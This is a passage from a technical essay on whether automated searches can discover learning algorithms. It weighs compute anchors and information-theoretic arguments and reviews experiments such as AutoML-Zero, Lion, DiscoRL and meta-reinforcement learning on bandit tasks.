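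Erdil estimates that the correction is at most about six orders of magnitude. He uses the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which evolution must complete several *hard steps*, each very unlikely in the time available. In Hanson's median scenario, an expanding civilisation arises on about one planet in 10²⁰. The correction can be far smaller than 10²⁰ because a developer may run one simulation for longer instead of starting many. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the running time to the power n. Hanson estimates about six steps, so running the simulation 2,000 times longer multiplies the chance by 2,000⁶, or nearly 10²⁰. With three steps, the low end of his range, it would have to run about five million times longer.

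Erdil also gives a reason for making no correction. If hard steps were evenly spaced, the latest would have occurred about 300 million years ago, but the abilities behind general intelligence appeared within about the last ten million years, which suggests that the final stretch was easy. However, Cotra's anchor covers 600 million years, so it would still include a hard step 300 million years ago. Erdil's argument therefore applies only to a developer who can start from something as capable as an animal of that time.

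The selection effect doesn't bias the lifetime anchor, because billions of children have learned to speak and reason, and anyone can see how often learning fails. Accounting for the effect therefore raises the estimated computation for evolution's search, but not for learning in a brain that already exists.

### What a search learns from 500 lifetimes

Automated design doesn't have to copy evolution, so a more efficient search may be possible even if repeating evolution would take a lot of computation. But Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that an outer loop, which searches over designs, gets too little information to invent a learning algorithm. This objection also applies to more efficient searches, as long as every candidate needs a long lifetime of learning. He puts the amount of information at "only dozens of bits", where a bit is the answer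 to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

The anchors make it possible to work through an example. If one lifetime costs 10²⁴ FLOP, a budget the size of Grok 4's training run pays for

5 × 10²⁶ / 10²⁴ = 500 lifetimes

Suppose the search tries 500 designs and keeps the best. Identifying one design out of 500 takes log₂(500) bits, or about 9. That is about enough to choose values for three settings with eight options each, which have 8³ = 512 combinations.

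The search could also work step by step, changing the design, running a lifetime, and then accepting or rejecting the change. Each decision conveys at most one bit, so 500 decisions convey at most 500 bits, about as much as 60 characters of plain text. The total reaches 500 only if the search accepts half of the changes. If it accepts one in ten, each decision conveys about 0.47 bits, for a total of about 235. Recording a score to three decimal places instead of only accepting or rejecting could raise the limit to about 5,000 bits, though part of each score would reflect luck. For comparison, the human genome holds about six billion bits.

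Using the budget this way also means that the winning agent has had only one five-hundredth of the training it could have had if the developer had picked a design at the outset and put the whole budget into one run.

The calculation limits how much information a search can add to its starting point, but not how useful that information is. In the one-weight case, choosing among four learning rates took only two bits, but it determined whether the weight reached the target or ended up further away than it started. If someone has already filled the search space with 500 promising learning rules, 9 bits can pick out an excellent one. The people who wrote the rules would deserve most of the credit, which is roughly Byrnes's view of such searches.

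### Ways to get more information

The most obvious remedy is to make each lifetime shorter or smaller. Miconi could afford half a million lifetimes because each had only 400 trials and a tiny network. With the same total budget, the numbers change as follows:

| Cost of one lifetime (FLOP) | Number of lifetimes | Bits from picking the best | Most bits from accepting or rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
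| 10²⁴ | 500 | 9 | 500 |
| 10²² | 50,000 | 16 | 50,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 million | 22 | 5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 500 million | 29 | 500 million |

Reducing the compute each lifetime takes helps little if a search picks a single winner, because the bits of information gained grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It helps much more if the search builds on its earlier choices, but such a search only works if designs that do well in small runs also do well in large ones. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is a forecast for one family of designs and doesn't show that small runs can rank very different learning rules correctly.

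The search can also keep an agent's weights after changing its design, as POET did when it moved trained walkers between courses. If keeping the weights cuts each test to 1% of a lifetime, the budget allows 50,000 tests instead of 500. But the old weights have to work in the new design. They remain usable if the learning rate changes but may not if the architecture is completely different, so this method favours small modifications.

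Gradients provide another way around the limit. In a network with 175 billion weights, gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight at every step. The information in these slopes overlaps a great deal, but together they give far more guidance than a single score at the end of a run. Byrnes says that AlphaStar's training used many gigabytes of information. An outer loop can use gradients too, by calculating how each number in a design affects the finished agent's score. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning does this for initial weights, and DiscoRL, a program that searches for reinforcement learning rules, does it for the rule itself. The method needs designs that can vary smoothly, and tracing the effect of a change through a long run of learning takes a lot of computation.

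Cotra's intermediate anchors give an idea of how expensive. Three of them assume that developers train a brain-sized network by gradient descent on many separate episodes, each long enough to show whether a change to the network helped. In simplified form, her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP the network uses per second of experience, H is the length of an episode in seconds, and N is the number of episodes. Suppose F is 10¹⁶, an episode lasts a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), and the network needs one episode for each of its 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. The product is about 10³⁸, which matches her median for long episodes. A network trained this way might learn to learn over a year, as evolution's products do, for a thousandth of evolution's cost. That is still 200 billion times as much as Grok 4's training. For episodes of around half a minute, her median falls to 10³¹, or 20,000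 times as much.

The computation needed for training depends heavily on the length of the lifetime, and Cotra is unsure how long it has to be. She considers a case in which a fixed fraction of the training goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. The average episode lasts about 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The computation therefore changes by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on how well short exercises prepare a system for long ones.

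### What evolution threw away

Evolution's search took a lot of computation partly because what each generation learned was lost when it died. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly after a long period of slow change. Once people could teach their children, each generation kept some of what the last had learned, and learning is much faster than evolution.

He estimates the difference in speed. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution takes a single step. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, then

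1.2 × 10⁹ / 10⁴ = 120,000

so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope considers the assumptions conservative, because an update in a brain is probably better at gathering information than a step of evolution.

The calculation is very rough. It treats one update in one brain as equal to one step of selection on a whole species, and Pope doesn't measure the fraction that culture keeps. If that fraction were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the ratio would be 1,200. But even a much smaller ratio would fit his explanation, which only requires culture to be considerably faster than genes.

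Pope concludes that AI developers have no reason to copy evolution's split between search over designs and learning within a lifetime. They keep the network that gradient descent produces, and they put most of their compute into one large run instead of millions of small ones with slightly different designs. He doubts that OpenAI used as much compute in total on tuning GPT-4 as on the final run, though he has no measurement of this.

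Pope also concludes that AI probably won't repeat the sudden jump, because AI development has no comparable store of wasted learning. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the earlier models' training would save little, because each new model uses much more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11% of the newest one's total. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly if AI systems begin to do AI research or look for their own training data, but he doesn't think we can infer from evolution how sudden that would be.

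A commenter on Pope's post asked whether long *chains of thought*, the written reasoning that newer models produce before answering, bring back the situation he describes. A model may take many reasoning steps on a hard problem before training updates its weights once. Another commenter pointed out two differences from evolution. Training can use the content of the reasoning as well as the result, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its weights when a chain of thought ends, while an animal's offspring start with an untrained brain.

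Despite these differences, some of what models learn is still wasted. If a model with fixed weights works something out in a conversation, the discovery is lost unless someone saves it or trains a model on it. A practical way to collect such discoveries from millions of conversations would resemble the invention of culture. The size of the effect would depend on how much models learn in use that their training hadn't already taught them. Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all is therefore too strong. Evolution shows what can happen when learners begin to pass on some of the knowledge that used to be lost, and the same change could happen in AI development.

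Culture also affects the lifetime anchor. A modern child learns from words, tools and ideas that earlier people worked out, and without them 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to produce an educated adult. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of their brains had used the full 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 10³⁵ FLOP. This is an upper limit on the human thinking behind today's culture, since many people died young and most thoughts leave no record. A language model gets much of the result of that thinking by training on text, so its developers don't have to repeat it.

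### What these numbers can rule out

A literal rerun of evolution is out of reach. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the price of computation to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Even if it fell a millionfold from the price xAI paid for Grok 4, rerunning evolution would still cost 200 million times what xAI spent. Simulating the environment, or the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence, would add to that cost. A search that avoided evolution's inefficiency could cost much less, but it would be a different search, and its cost would depend on how it worked.

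The information argument shows only that a search can't invent a complicated learning rule on today's computing budgets if it tests each design over a full human-sized lifetime, keeps nothing learned in that lifetime and receives only a final score. Finding such a rule requires either that people supply most of the design in advance or that the search use short lifetimes, inherited weights or gradients. Modern searches already use all three, so the argument applies less strongly to them.

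A design better than the brain might need less than the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a worse one might never match the brain. We also can't infer from this figure who will find a good design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the critics in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection, would discard the anchors because he thinks AI advances through new kinds of algorithm. He argues that no amount of computation would have turned ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, into GPT-3. Carl Shulman replied that software progress has mostly followed hardware, with researchers finding the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after it becomes available. If Yudkowsky is right, human insight is the scarce resource, and estimates in FLOP don't measure it. If Shulman is right, cheaper computation will lead to better designs, but these could come from engineers learning from more experiments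 just as easily as from automated search becoming affordable.

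## Experiments in searching for architectures and learning rules

Some automated searches already need little enough compute to be practical, and they differ mainly in how much of the design is left to the search. Architecture search only arranges parts that people designed. At the other extreme, AutoML-Zero searches for a whole learning algorithm, starting from school mathematics. Lion and DiscoRL fall in between, because people supply most of a working system and the search finds one important piece of it.

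The amount of freedom a search has matters when judging its results. Byrnes gave the Co-Reyes search little credit for finding temporal-difference (TD) learning because its designers had made sure the search space contained it. Architecture search has a simple test for this problem.

### Random search as a baseline

*Neural architecture search* automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. A program proposes an architecture, trains a network with that architecture, measures its accuracy on new examples, and uses the result to make better proposals. In Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's 2016 version, another neural network proposed the architectures and was trained by reinforcement learning, with each trained network's accuracy as the reward.

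People make many of the design decisions before an architecture search begins. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that the search usually combines sophisticated layers designed by experts, and that every candidate has to learn by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating slopes in a network with many layers. Researchers also choose the search space so that many of the designs in it are good.

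A researcher can measure how much a search method adds by comparing it with random search, which means picking designs from the same space at random, training them and keeping the best. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar made this comparison in 2019. Real and colleagues cite them and two other groups for the finding that advanced methods often do only marginally better than random search.

We would expect this result in a space full of good designs. If one design in twenty is excellent, sixty random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one. Most of the credit then belongs to the people who defined the space. The finding weakens Clune's use of architecture search as evidence that programs are taking over design. However, random search is still an automated outer loop, and it saves an engineer from testing sixty networks by hand.

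### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues wanted to give the search far fewer hints. Each candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with three parts. *Setup* sets the initial values of some stored numbers. *Predict* takes an example and outputs an answer. *Learn* then receives the correct answer and can change the stored numbers. All three parts start empty, and the search fills them with instructions from a list of 65 mathematical operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

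To score a program, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new ones. The score is the median accuracy over several tasks.

The search is a simple form of evolution. Each process keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs and repeatedly deletes the oldest, picks ten of the others at random, and copies the best of those ten, usually with a random change. The change may add or remove an instruction, alter what an instruction works on, or replace one of the program's three parts with random instructions.

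In one experiment, small neural networks with random weights generated the correct answers for the tasks, and an evolutionary search produced a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent. The search had no operation for computing derivatives, so it had to build that calculation from simpler steps.

The researchers then evolved programs to tell apart pairs of categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The best programs beat a simple neural network trained by gradient descent. These programs multiplied inputs together, scaled the gradient to a standard size, and averaged the weights over training. The improvement carried over to other collections of images.

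In another experiment, the population started from a working algorithm instead of empty programs. When training examples were scarce, evolution added something like *dropout*, a technique that adds random disturbances during training so that a network doesn't memorise its examples. When the program had to learn quickly, evolution made the learning rate shrink over time.

Machine learning researchers already knew all of these techniques. AutoML-Zero therefore shows that a search that starts from elementary operations can find good ideas about learning, but not that it can find ideas people have missed.

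The search was affordable only because the tasks were tiny. The researchers reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, so one processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. Part of this speed came from recognising programs that behaved like earlier ones and reusing their scores. With 100 to 1,000 processes running for five days, the total comes to between

432,000 seconds × 2,000 × 100 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁰

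and about 4 × 10¹² programs. Even on a trivial task, as few as one program in 10¹² may be any good, so random search made too little progress. Evolution did better because it could build on programs that were partly right.

Each of these programs had a lifetime of less than a millisecond, so the search could run a great many of them. These short lifetimes are also the main reason to doubt that the method would work on a learner that needs weeks of training.

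### Lion

Searching for only one part of a learning algorithm can take much less computation than searching for the whole. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* describes a search for an *optimiser*, the procedure that turns slopes into changes to the weights. Adam, the standard hand-made optimiser, keeps running averages of the slope and of its square for every weight, and uses the second average to adjust the size of each step.

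The search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) produced Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". In simplified form, Lion does this for each weight w:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

w ← w − α × sign(m)

Here g is the current slope, m is its running average, β sets how slowly the average changes, and α is the learning rate. The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves the same distance no matter how steep its slope is. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it keeps only one average.

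In the one-weight network from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.4 and no averaging, a sign update always moves the weight by 0.4. The weight reaches 2.8 after seven steps and then alternates between 3.2 and 2.8, while ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as it approaches 3. Lion needs a smaller learning rate than Adam because its updates are larger overall.

Lion trained language models about as well as Adam or better, and Google has used it in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click on. Few other learning rules found by automated search have been used commercially. The same paper reports cases where Lion's improvement over hand-made optimisers is small or may be due to chance.

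*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of the Lion search tested 30,000 candidates. That is a tiny fraction of the number AutoML-Zero tested, but the Lion search began from optimisers that people had written, which gave it a large head start.

A later evolutionary search also found updates that use only the sign, though its optimiser kept some of Adam's scaling. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents this as independent support for the idea behind Lion. The evolved settings made the optimiser react faster to recent slopes than Adam does. This may suit only the 500-step training runs that the search used to score candidates, which is the usual risk of replacing long lifetimes with short ones.

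### LPG, the forerunner of DiscoRL

Lion still relies on people to define the error it reduces. Defining that error is harder in reinforcement learning, because nobody tells the agent which action was right. Most hand-written learning rules have the agent predict its future reward and use the prediction to judge its actions. Researchers don't yet know whether future reward is the best thing to predict.

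*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) uses a search to determine both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a neural network with about 200,000 weights. According to Goldie and colleagues, its inputs are the reward, whether the episode has ended, the weight given to later rewards, the probability of the action taken, and the agent's predictions for the current and next moments. The network was trained using agents in simple grid worlds.

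### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL applies the same idea to much harder games. It comes from Google DeepMind, where Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described it in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an article in *Nature*. A set of notes on the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, lists five outputs that the agent computes from what it observes:

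| Output | What it contains | Who decides its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| π | The probability of each action | The researchers |
| q | The future reward expected from each action | The researchers |
| p | An extra prediction about the agent's policy, for each action | The researchers |
| y | A list of numbers for the current situation | The search |
| z | A list of numbers for each possible action | The search |

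At the start, y and z have no meaning at all. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, decides what the agent should learn to put there. One round of learning goes like this:

1. The agent plays for a short stretch. The program records its outputs, its rewards and whether the episode ended.
2. The meta-network reads this record from the end to the beginning. For each moment, it produces a target for π, a target for y and a target for z.
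3. Gradient descent changes the agent's weights so that its outputs move towards the targets. The outputs q and p have targets that the researchers defined.
4. After several such updates, the program estimates how to change the meta-network so that the agent would have earned more reward.

If we mark the targets with hats, the error that the agent reduces in step 3 is

L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

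where D measures how far apart a target and an output are, and L_aux covers q and p.

This process can give a number in y a meaning. Suppose the meta-network happens to set a high target for the number whenever a large reward comes later in the record. The agent then learns to raise the number before large rewards. If this helps the meta-network produce better targets for the policy, step 4 reinforces this pattern. Otherwise, the number can come to mean something else.

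Step 4 requires a gradient that runs through the agent's own learning. If η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for the agent's weights and J for the reward, the gradient is approximately

∇J(η) ≈ the average of (∂θ/∂η) × (∂J/∂θ)

The left factor in the product is how much a change in the rule would have changed the trained agent, and the right factor is how much that change in the agent would have changed the reward.

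Take an agent that consists of one number θ, starting at 0, and a rule that consists of one number η, which serves as the target. Each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards η. After one update θ is 0.1η, and after two it is 0.19η. If every extra unit of θ earns 5 more points, then raising η by 1 adds

0.19 × 5 = 0.95 points

The program computes this figure with calculus, so it doesn't need to train a second agent for comparison. In a real meta-network, the same calculation gives a separate slope for every weight. DiscoRL therefore avoids the problem of getting only one score per lifetime.

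The calculation covers a limited number of updates because following a whole lifetime would take too much memory and computation. Goldie and colleagues warn that cutting such calculations short introduces a bias. A change to the rule that helps only much later in an agent's life may get no credit.

### What DiscoRL achieved

Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues ran the search twice. They produced the rule Disco57 from 57 Atari video games. For Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

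The learning rule Disco57 achieved an *interquartile mean* of 13.86 on Atari games, higher than any earlier published rule in the comparison. To calculate this score, researchers rescale the result in each game so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. If random play earns 10 points and the human 110, an agent with 1,396 points gets 13.86. Researchers then drop the lowest and highest quarters of the rescaled results and average the rest. This prevents a few enormous scores from inflating the average, but it also leaves out the games in which an agent does worst.

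The search had already fitted Disco57 to those same 57 games, so the Atari score can't tell us how well the rule works elsewhere. The results on other games are more informative. The *Paper Notes* give these results and the cost of each search:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learning at once | 128 | 206 |
| Processor cores (TPUv3) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hours | 64 | 60 |
| Core-hours | 65,536 | 122,880 |
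| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods, although unseen | Better still, but used in the search |
| Crafter, a survival game (unseen) | Competitive | Human level |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (unseen) | Lower than Disco103 | Close to the best result, from DeepMind's MuZero |

Disco57 also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long, complicated dungeon game, without the special rewards or subtasks that people often design for it. ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack look very different from Atari and offer different actions, so the search must have found something more general than tricks for Atari.

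The rule discovered using 103 environments did better than the rule discovered using 57 on every reported result outside Atari. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues conclude that the search improves with more environments, more varied environments and more experience. Comparing the two rules can't separate these causes, because the search with 103 environments also used almost twice as many core-hours.

The search found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, as much play as three ordinary full-length experiments on each game. An engineer inventing a rule by trial and error would probably need more than three attempts. However, the 600 million steps don't include the work of designing the search, which several of the same researchers had been doing since LPG.

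A TPUv3 core can perform about 6 × 10¹³ operations per second at its peak, so the Disco103 search used at most about 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and a small fraction of Cotra's figure for one human lifetime. A search for a learning rule therefore doesn't need as much compute as a frontier model if the agents are small and can learn a game fairly quickly. This doesn't show that the search would work as well on learners the size of Grok 4, although Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that the rule also trains agents with many more weights, and on much more data, than the ones in the search.

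### What the search found and what people supplied

The predictions in y and z capture more than future reward. Some rise sharply just before important events, such as a large reward, and some contain information about how undecided the agent will soon be among its actions. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the reward prediction do.

The researchers then changed the agent's later predictions, and the targets for earlier moments changed a lot. The rule had therefore learned to set the agent's targets partly from the agent's own later predictions, as TD learning does with predictions of reward.

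People still designed the agent's architecture, the three outputs with fixed meanings, the measure of distance between outputs and targets, and the method for improving the meta-network. They also chose the games. The strongest results come from games with a fixed set of actions, and the approach has not yet shown similar success with robots, which have to control continuous movements.

People can describe what some of the predictions in the finished rule respond to, but they have no complete theory of what each one means or why this combination works.

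### Tests of the released rule

Google DeepMind's public code repository *DiscoRL* (2025) contains the weights of the learning rule Disco103 and a program for running new searches. Two papers from 2026 use Disco103 in new settings. Neither repeats the original search, so they test the rule but not the reliability of the search method.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) compared Disco103 with standard hand-made methods in small games and got mixed results. In a never-ending version of the game Catch, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN, a hand-made method, scored 0.77. In a target-following task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. After Luo reversed the controls in a simplified Breakout, agents using Disco103 finished with 8.8 points, while those using two other hand-made methods finished with 5.2 and 5.3.

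In a similar test in Catch, DQN recovered from reversed controls slightly better than Disco103 when Luo gave both methods the same capacity to store old experience. Disco103 had seemed much better when DQN was learning from a larger store, most of it collected before the controls were reversed.

Luo also examined the memory that Disco103 builds up over an agent's lifetime. With the memory intact, agents trained by the rule learned Catch well when rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their usual size. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the agents failed to learn at the three smallest scales. Evidently the rule, unlike a fixed formula, adjusts to the agent it is training.

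*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on tasks in which two or more agents learn together, although the search that produced it had involved only single agents. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, the hand-made method MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, a team using Disco103 improved by 1.07 points, but separating the contribution of the agent under test from its partner's showed that the agent itself had become slightly worse.

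These results are encouraging for a rule borrowed directly from another field, but they don't show that it is the best general choice. Luo led both papers, so they are not fully independent checks.

### Comparing ways to search

DiscoRL's rule is a network that people can't easily read, and Lion is a formula that fits on two lines. Goldie and colleagues investigated when each kind of result is possible. They compared several ways of finding parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm:

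- training a neural network to act as the rule, by gradients for LPG and by an evolution strategy for the others;
- training another network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first one;
- fitting a readable formula to the network's behaviour;
- asking a language model to write candidate rules as code, with the results of earlier candidates in its input.

The language model needed tens of candidates instead of thousands. It beat the other methods on a simple optimiser with eight inputs, both in the environments used for the search and in new ones. When the task was to improve one part of PPO, a widely used hand-made algorithm, its rules did worst in the search environments and best in new ones. These rules stayed close to PPO, which already works in many settings.

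The language model failed badly on one version of OPEN, an optimiser with many inputs, such as how far training has progressed and how inactive a neuron has become. The formulas failed too. On another version, the language model did best in new environments, but its best candidate was nearly identical to Adam. The researchers couldn't use a language model for LPG because there was no suitable hand-written algorithm to start from. They conclude that training a neural network is practically the only way to find a rule with many inputs.

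This suggests a trade-off. Searches that start near a human design need few trials and give results that people can read, but they tend to stay near that design. Giving a search more freedom means running many more trials, and the result is usually opaque. That would help explain why Byrnes had seen so few inscrutable learning rules, since until recently most searches stayed close to human designs.

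Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, and the language model's optimisers had the advantage of a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. The language model was OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, and newer models may handle more inputs.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found that other models also did worse when given more freedom, in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. They asked three open models to write missing parts of machine learning programs. The best model produced working code in 71% of attempts when one part was missing, but in only 41% when all the replaceable parts were missing. Standard human-written code ranked above all three models overall. The models were much weaker than the best available in 2026, so the decline is more informative than the percentages themselves.

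### Did the researchers put the answer in the space?

Every successful search has a space that contains its answer, so Byrnes's objection needs something more to have any force. It is strong if people deliberately included an answer they already knew, or if good answers are so common in the space that almost any method would find one. The experiments differ a lot in both respects:

| Search | What people supplied | What the search had to find |
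|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Expert-designed layers and backpropagation | An arrangement of the layers |
| Co-Reyes | The rest of the algorithm, and operations that can express TD learning | A short formula for the error |
| Lion | The network, its slopes, and existing optimisers to start from | A short program for changing the weights |
| DiscoRL | The agent's outputs, the form of the update, and a prediction of reward | The targets, and the meaning of y and z |
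| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations and three empty functions | The model and its learning rule |

The objection holds against architecture search, where randomly chosen architectures do almost as well as those found by searching, and against the claim that the Co-Reyes search invented TD learning. Byrnes calculated that the formula from that search contains at most 104 bits of information.

This objection is weaker against Lion. The search started among hand-made optimisers, and running averages of gradients were already familiar, so people had worked out most of the design. But they didn't already know of Lion and build it into the search, and the result was good enough to use. Lion fits Byrnes's broader view quite well, since people can read the formula and see roughly why it works.

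AutoML-Zero is the hardest case for the objection. The researchers did not include gradient descent among the operations, and specifying an answer as rare as one in 10¹² takes about 40 yes-or-no choices. They still helped the search by separating predicting from learning and, in the experiment that rediscovered neural networks, by using neural networks to produce the correct answers. Real and colleagues recognised this bias, so they moved on to photographs. The evolved programs were far too small to compete with the leading algorithms of the time, so they don't contradict Byrnes's claim that people invented all of those algorithms.

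DiscoRL competes with leading algorithms, and the objection applies to only part of it. Luo's description of the rule shows that the agent still learns to predict reward from a TD error that the researchers wrote themselves. They also made it easy for the search to find something like TD learning for y and z, by giving the meta-network later predictions before it sets targets for earlier ones. If DiscoRL had found only that, Byrnes could answer as he did about Co-Reyes. But the researchers didn't specify that the agent should predict how undecided it would soon be, or how to combine such predictions into a better policy.

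Byrnes's argument that outer loops are too slow to supply much information doesn't rule out this kind of search either, because DiscoRL gets a gradient for every weight of the meta-network as well as a final score.

DiscoRL therefore overturns Byrnes's claim that no leading learning rule has come from a search, at least for video games. He made the claim in 2021, when it was much easier to defend. DiscoRL also comes close to what he said would prove him wrong, a leading learning algorithm whose programmers can't explain why it learns. Its programmers can explain the framework, since they wrote it, but they can only partly explain what the meta-network does inside it.

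Clune's forecast about AGI remains open, because people still did much of the design work and the discovered rule has proved itself mainly in games. He can cite the steady improvement from LPG to Disco57 to Disco103 as the kind of progress he predicted. But for his forecast to come true, a discovered rule would have to replace human-designed ones in the most important systems. Luo notes that language models that improve through reinforcement learning use rules written by people, such as PPO and GRPO.

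## Experiments in which training produces a network that learns

Lion and DiscoRL are rules for changing a network's weights, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights fixed. Nobody wrote the procedure that GPT-3 uses to learn in context. The development of this kind of learning is hard to observe in a model the size of GPT-3 but much easier to observe in small networks, where researchers also know exactly what the training contained.

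### Two slot machines

A *bandit* problem is a choice between slot machines, or *arms*, that pay out with different probabilities. The player doesn't know the probabilities and has a fixed number of pulls. Trying an unfamiliar arm may reveal a better one, but it uses up a pull.

Suppose there are two arms, each pays 1 or 0, and each arm's probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If an arm has paid s times and failed f times, the best estimate of its probability is

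(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

| What has happened so far | Estimate for the left arm | Estimate for the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left paid | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Left paid, then failed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left paid, then failed twice | 2/5 | 1/2 |

A good player would switch arms in the third row, where the estimates are equal, because the untried arm has more left to reveal.

A programmer could write a procedure like this in a few lines. Two groups instead trained networks on thousands of bandit problems to see whether a procedure would emerge: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used *recurrent* networks, whose activations at one moment are among the inputs at the next. Training goes like this:

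1. The program draws new probabilities for the arms and clears the network's activations.
2. Before each pull, the network receives its last choice and the reward that followed, and then picks an arm.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so that the network will collect more reward over a whole game.
4. The program starts a new game with new probabilities.

The weights can't store which arm is better, because that changes from game to game, but they can store a way of using the rewards so far. The network can keep anything like s and f only in its activations. Each game is one lifetime for the network, and the training across games is the outer loop.

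Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 recurrent units on 20,000 games of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on new games. It lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-made methods, but more than the Gittins index, an optimal method for this kind of problem. A network trained without the reward input did no better than chance, so the improvement within a game came from the rewards. The published curves average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so the result also reflects a good deal of selection.

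### Procedures that fit their tasks

In another version, one arm always pays with probability 0.25 and the other with 0.75. If the left arm fails on the first pull, there is now a 75% chance that the right arm is the good one, and its expected payout is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

A player who treats the arms as unrelated would still expect 0.5 from the right arm. Networks trained on linked arms used the link. They did better than networks trained on unrelated arms when the arms were linked, but worse when the arms were unrelated.

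Wang and colleagues also built a game with eleven arms and only five pulls. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, but the size of its payout revealed which arm paid 5. The trained network pulled that last arm once and then chose the best one. In games where payout probabilities drifted, the network behaved as if it used a higher learning rate when the drift was faster. In a 1949 experiment, the psychologist Harlow taught monkeys to choose between two objects. In a version of this experiment for networks, a network saw two unfamiliar pictures and had to find out which one earned a reward. With the best settings, only 43% of training runs produced a network that always chose correctly from the second attempt on.

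The algorithm that trained the weights has none of these habits. It makes small changes over thousands of games, yet it produced a faster and more specialised learner than itself. The 2022 paper *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* says that a perfectly trained network would mimic the ideal player for the range of bandit problems in its training. People chose that range, so they also determined which learner the training should find.

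The outer loop does not always find it. Duan and colleagues compared their networks with hand-made methods on larger problems. The last column gives the expected total for a player who knew the best arm from the start:

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index (approximate) | Trained network | Best arm every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
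| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate a Gittins player on the hardest problem, and it matched the Gittins score. A network of that size could therefore carry out the better procedure, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

### AdA

Bandit tasks need very little perception or movement. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, applied the same idea to XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional world that their agent, AdA, sees through a first-person camera. Each task has its own goal, layout and rules. For example, a yellow sphere might turn into a purple cube when it comes near a black one. Some of the rules are often hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

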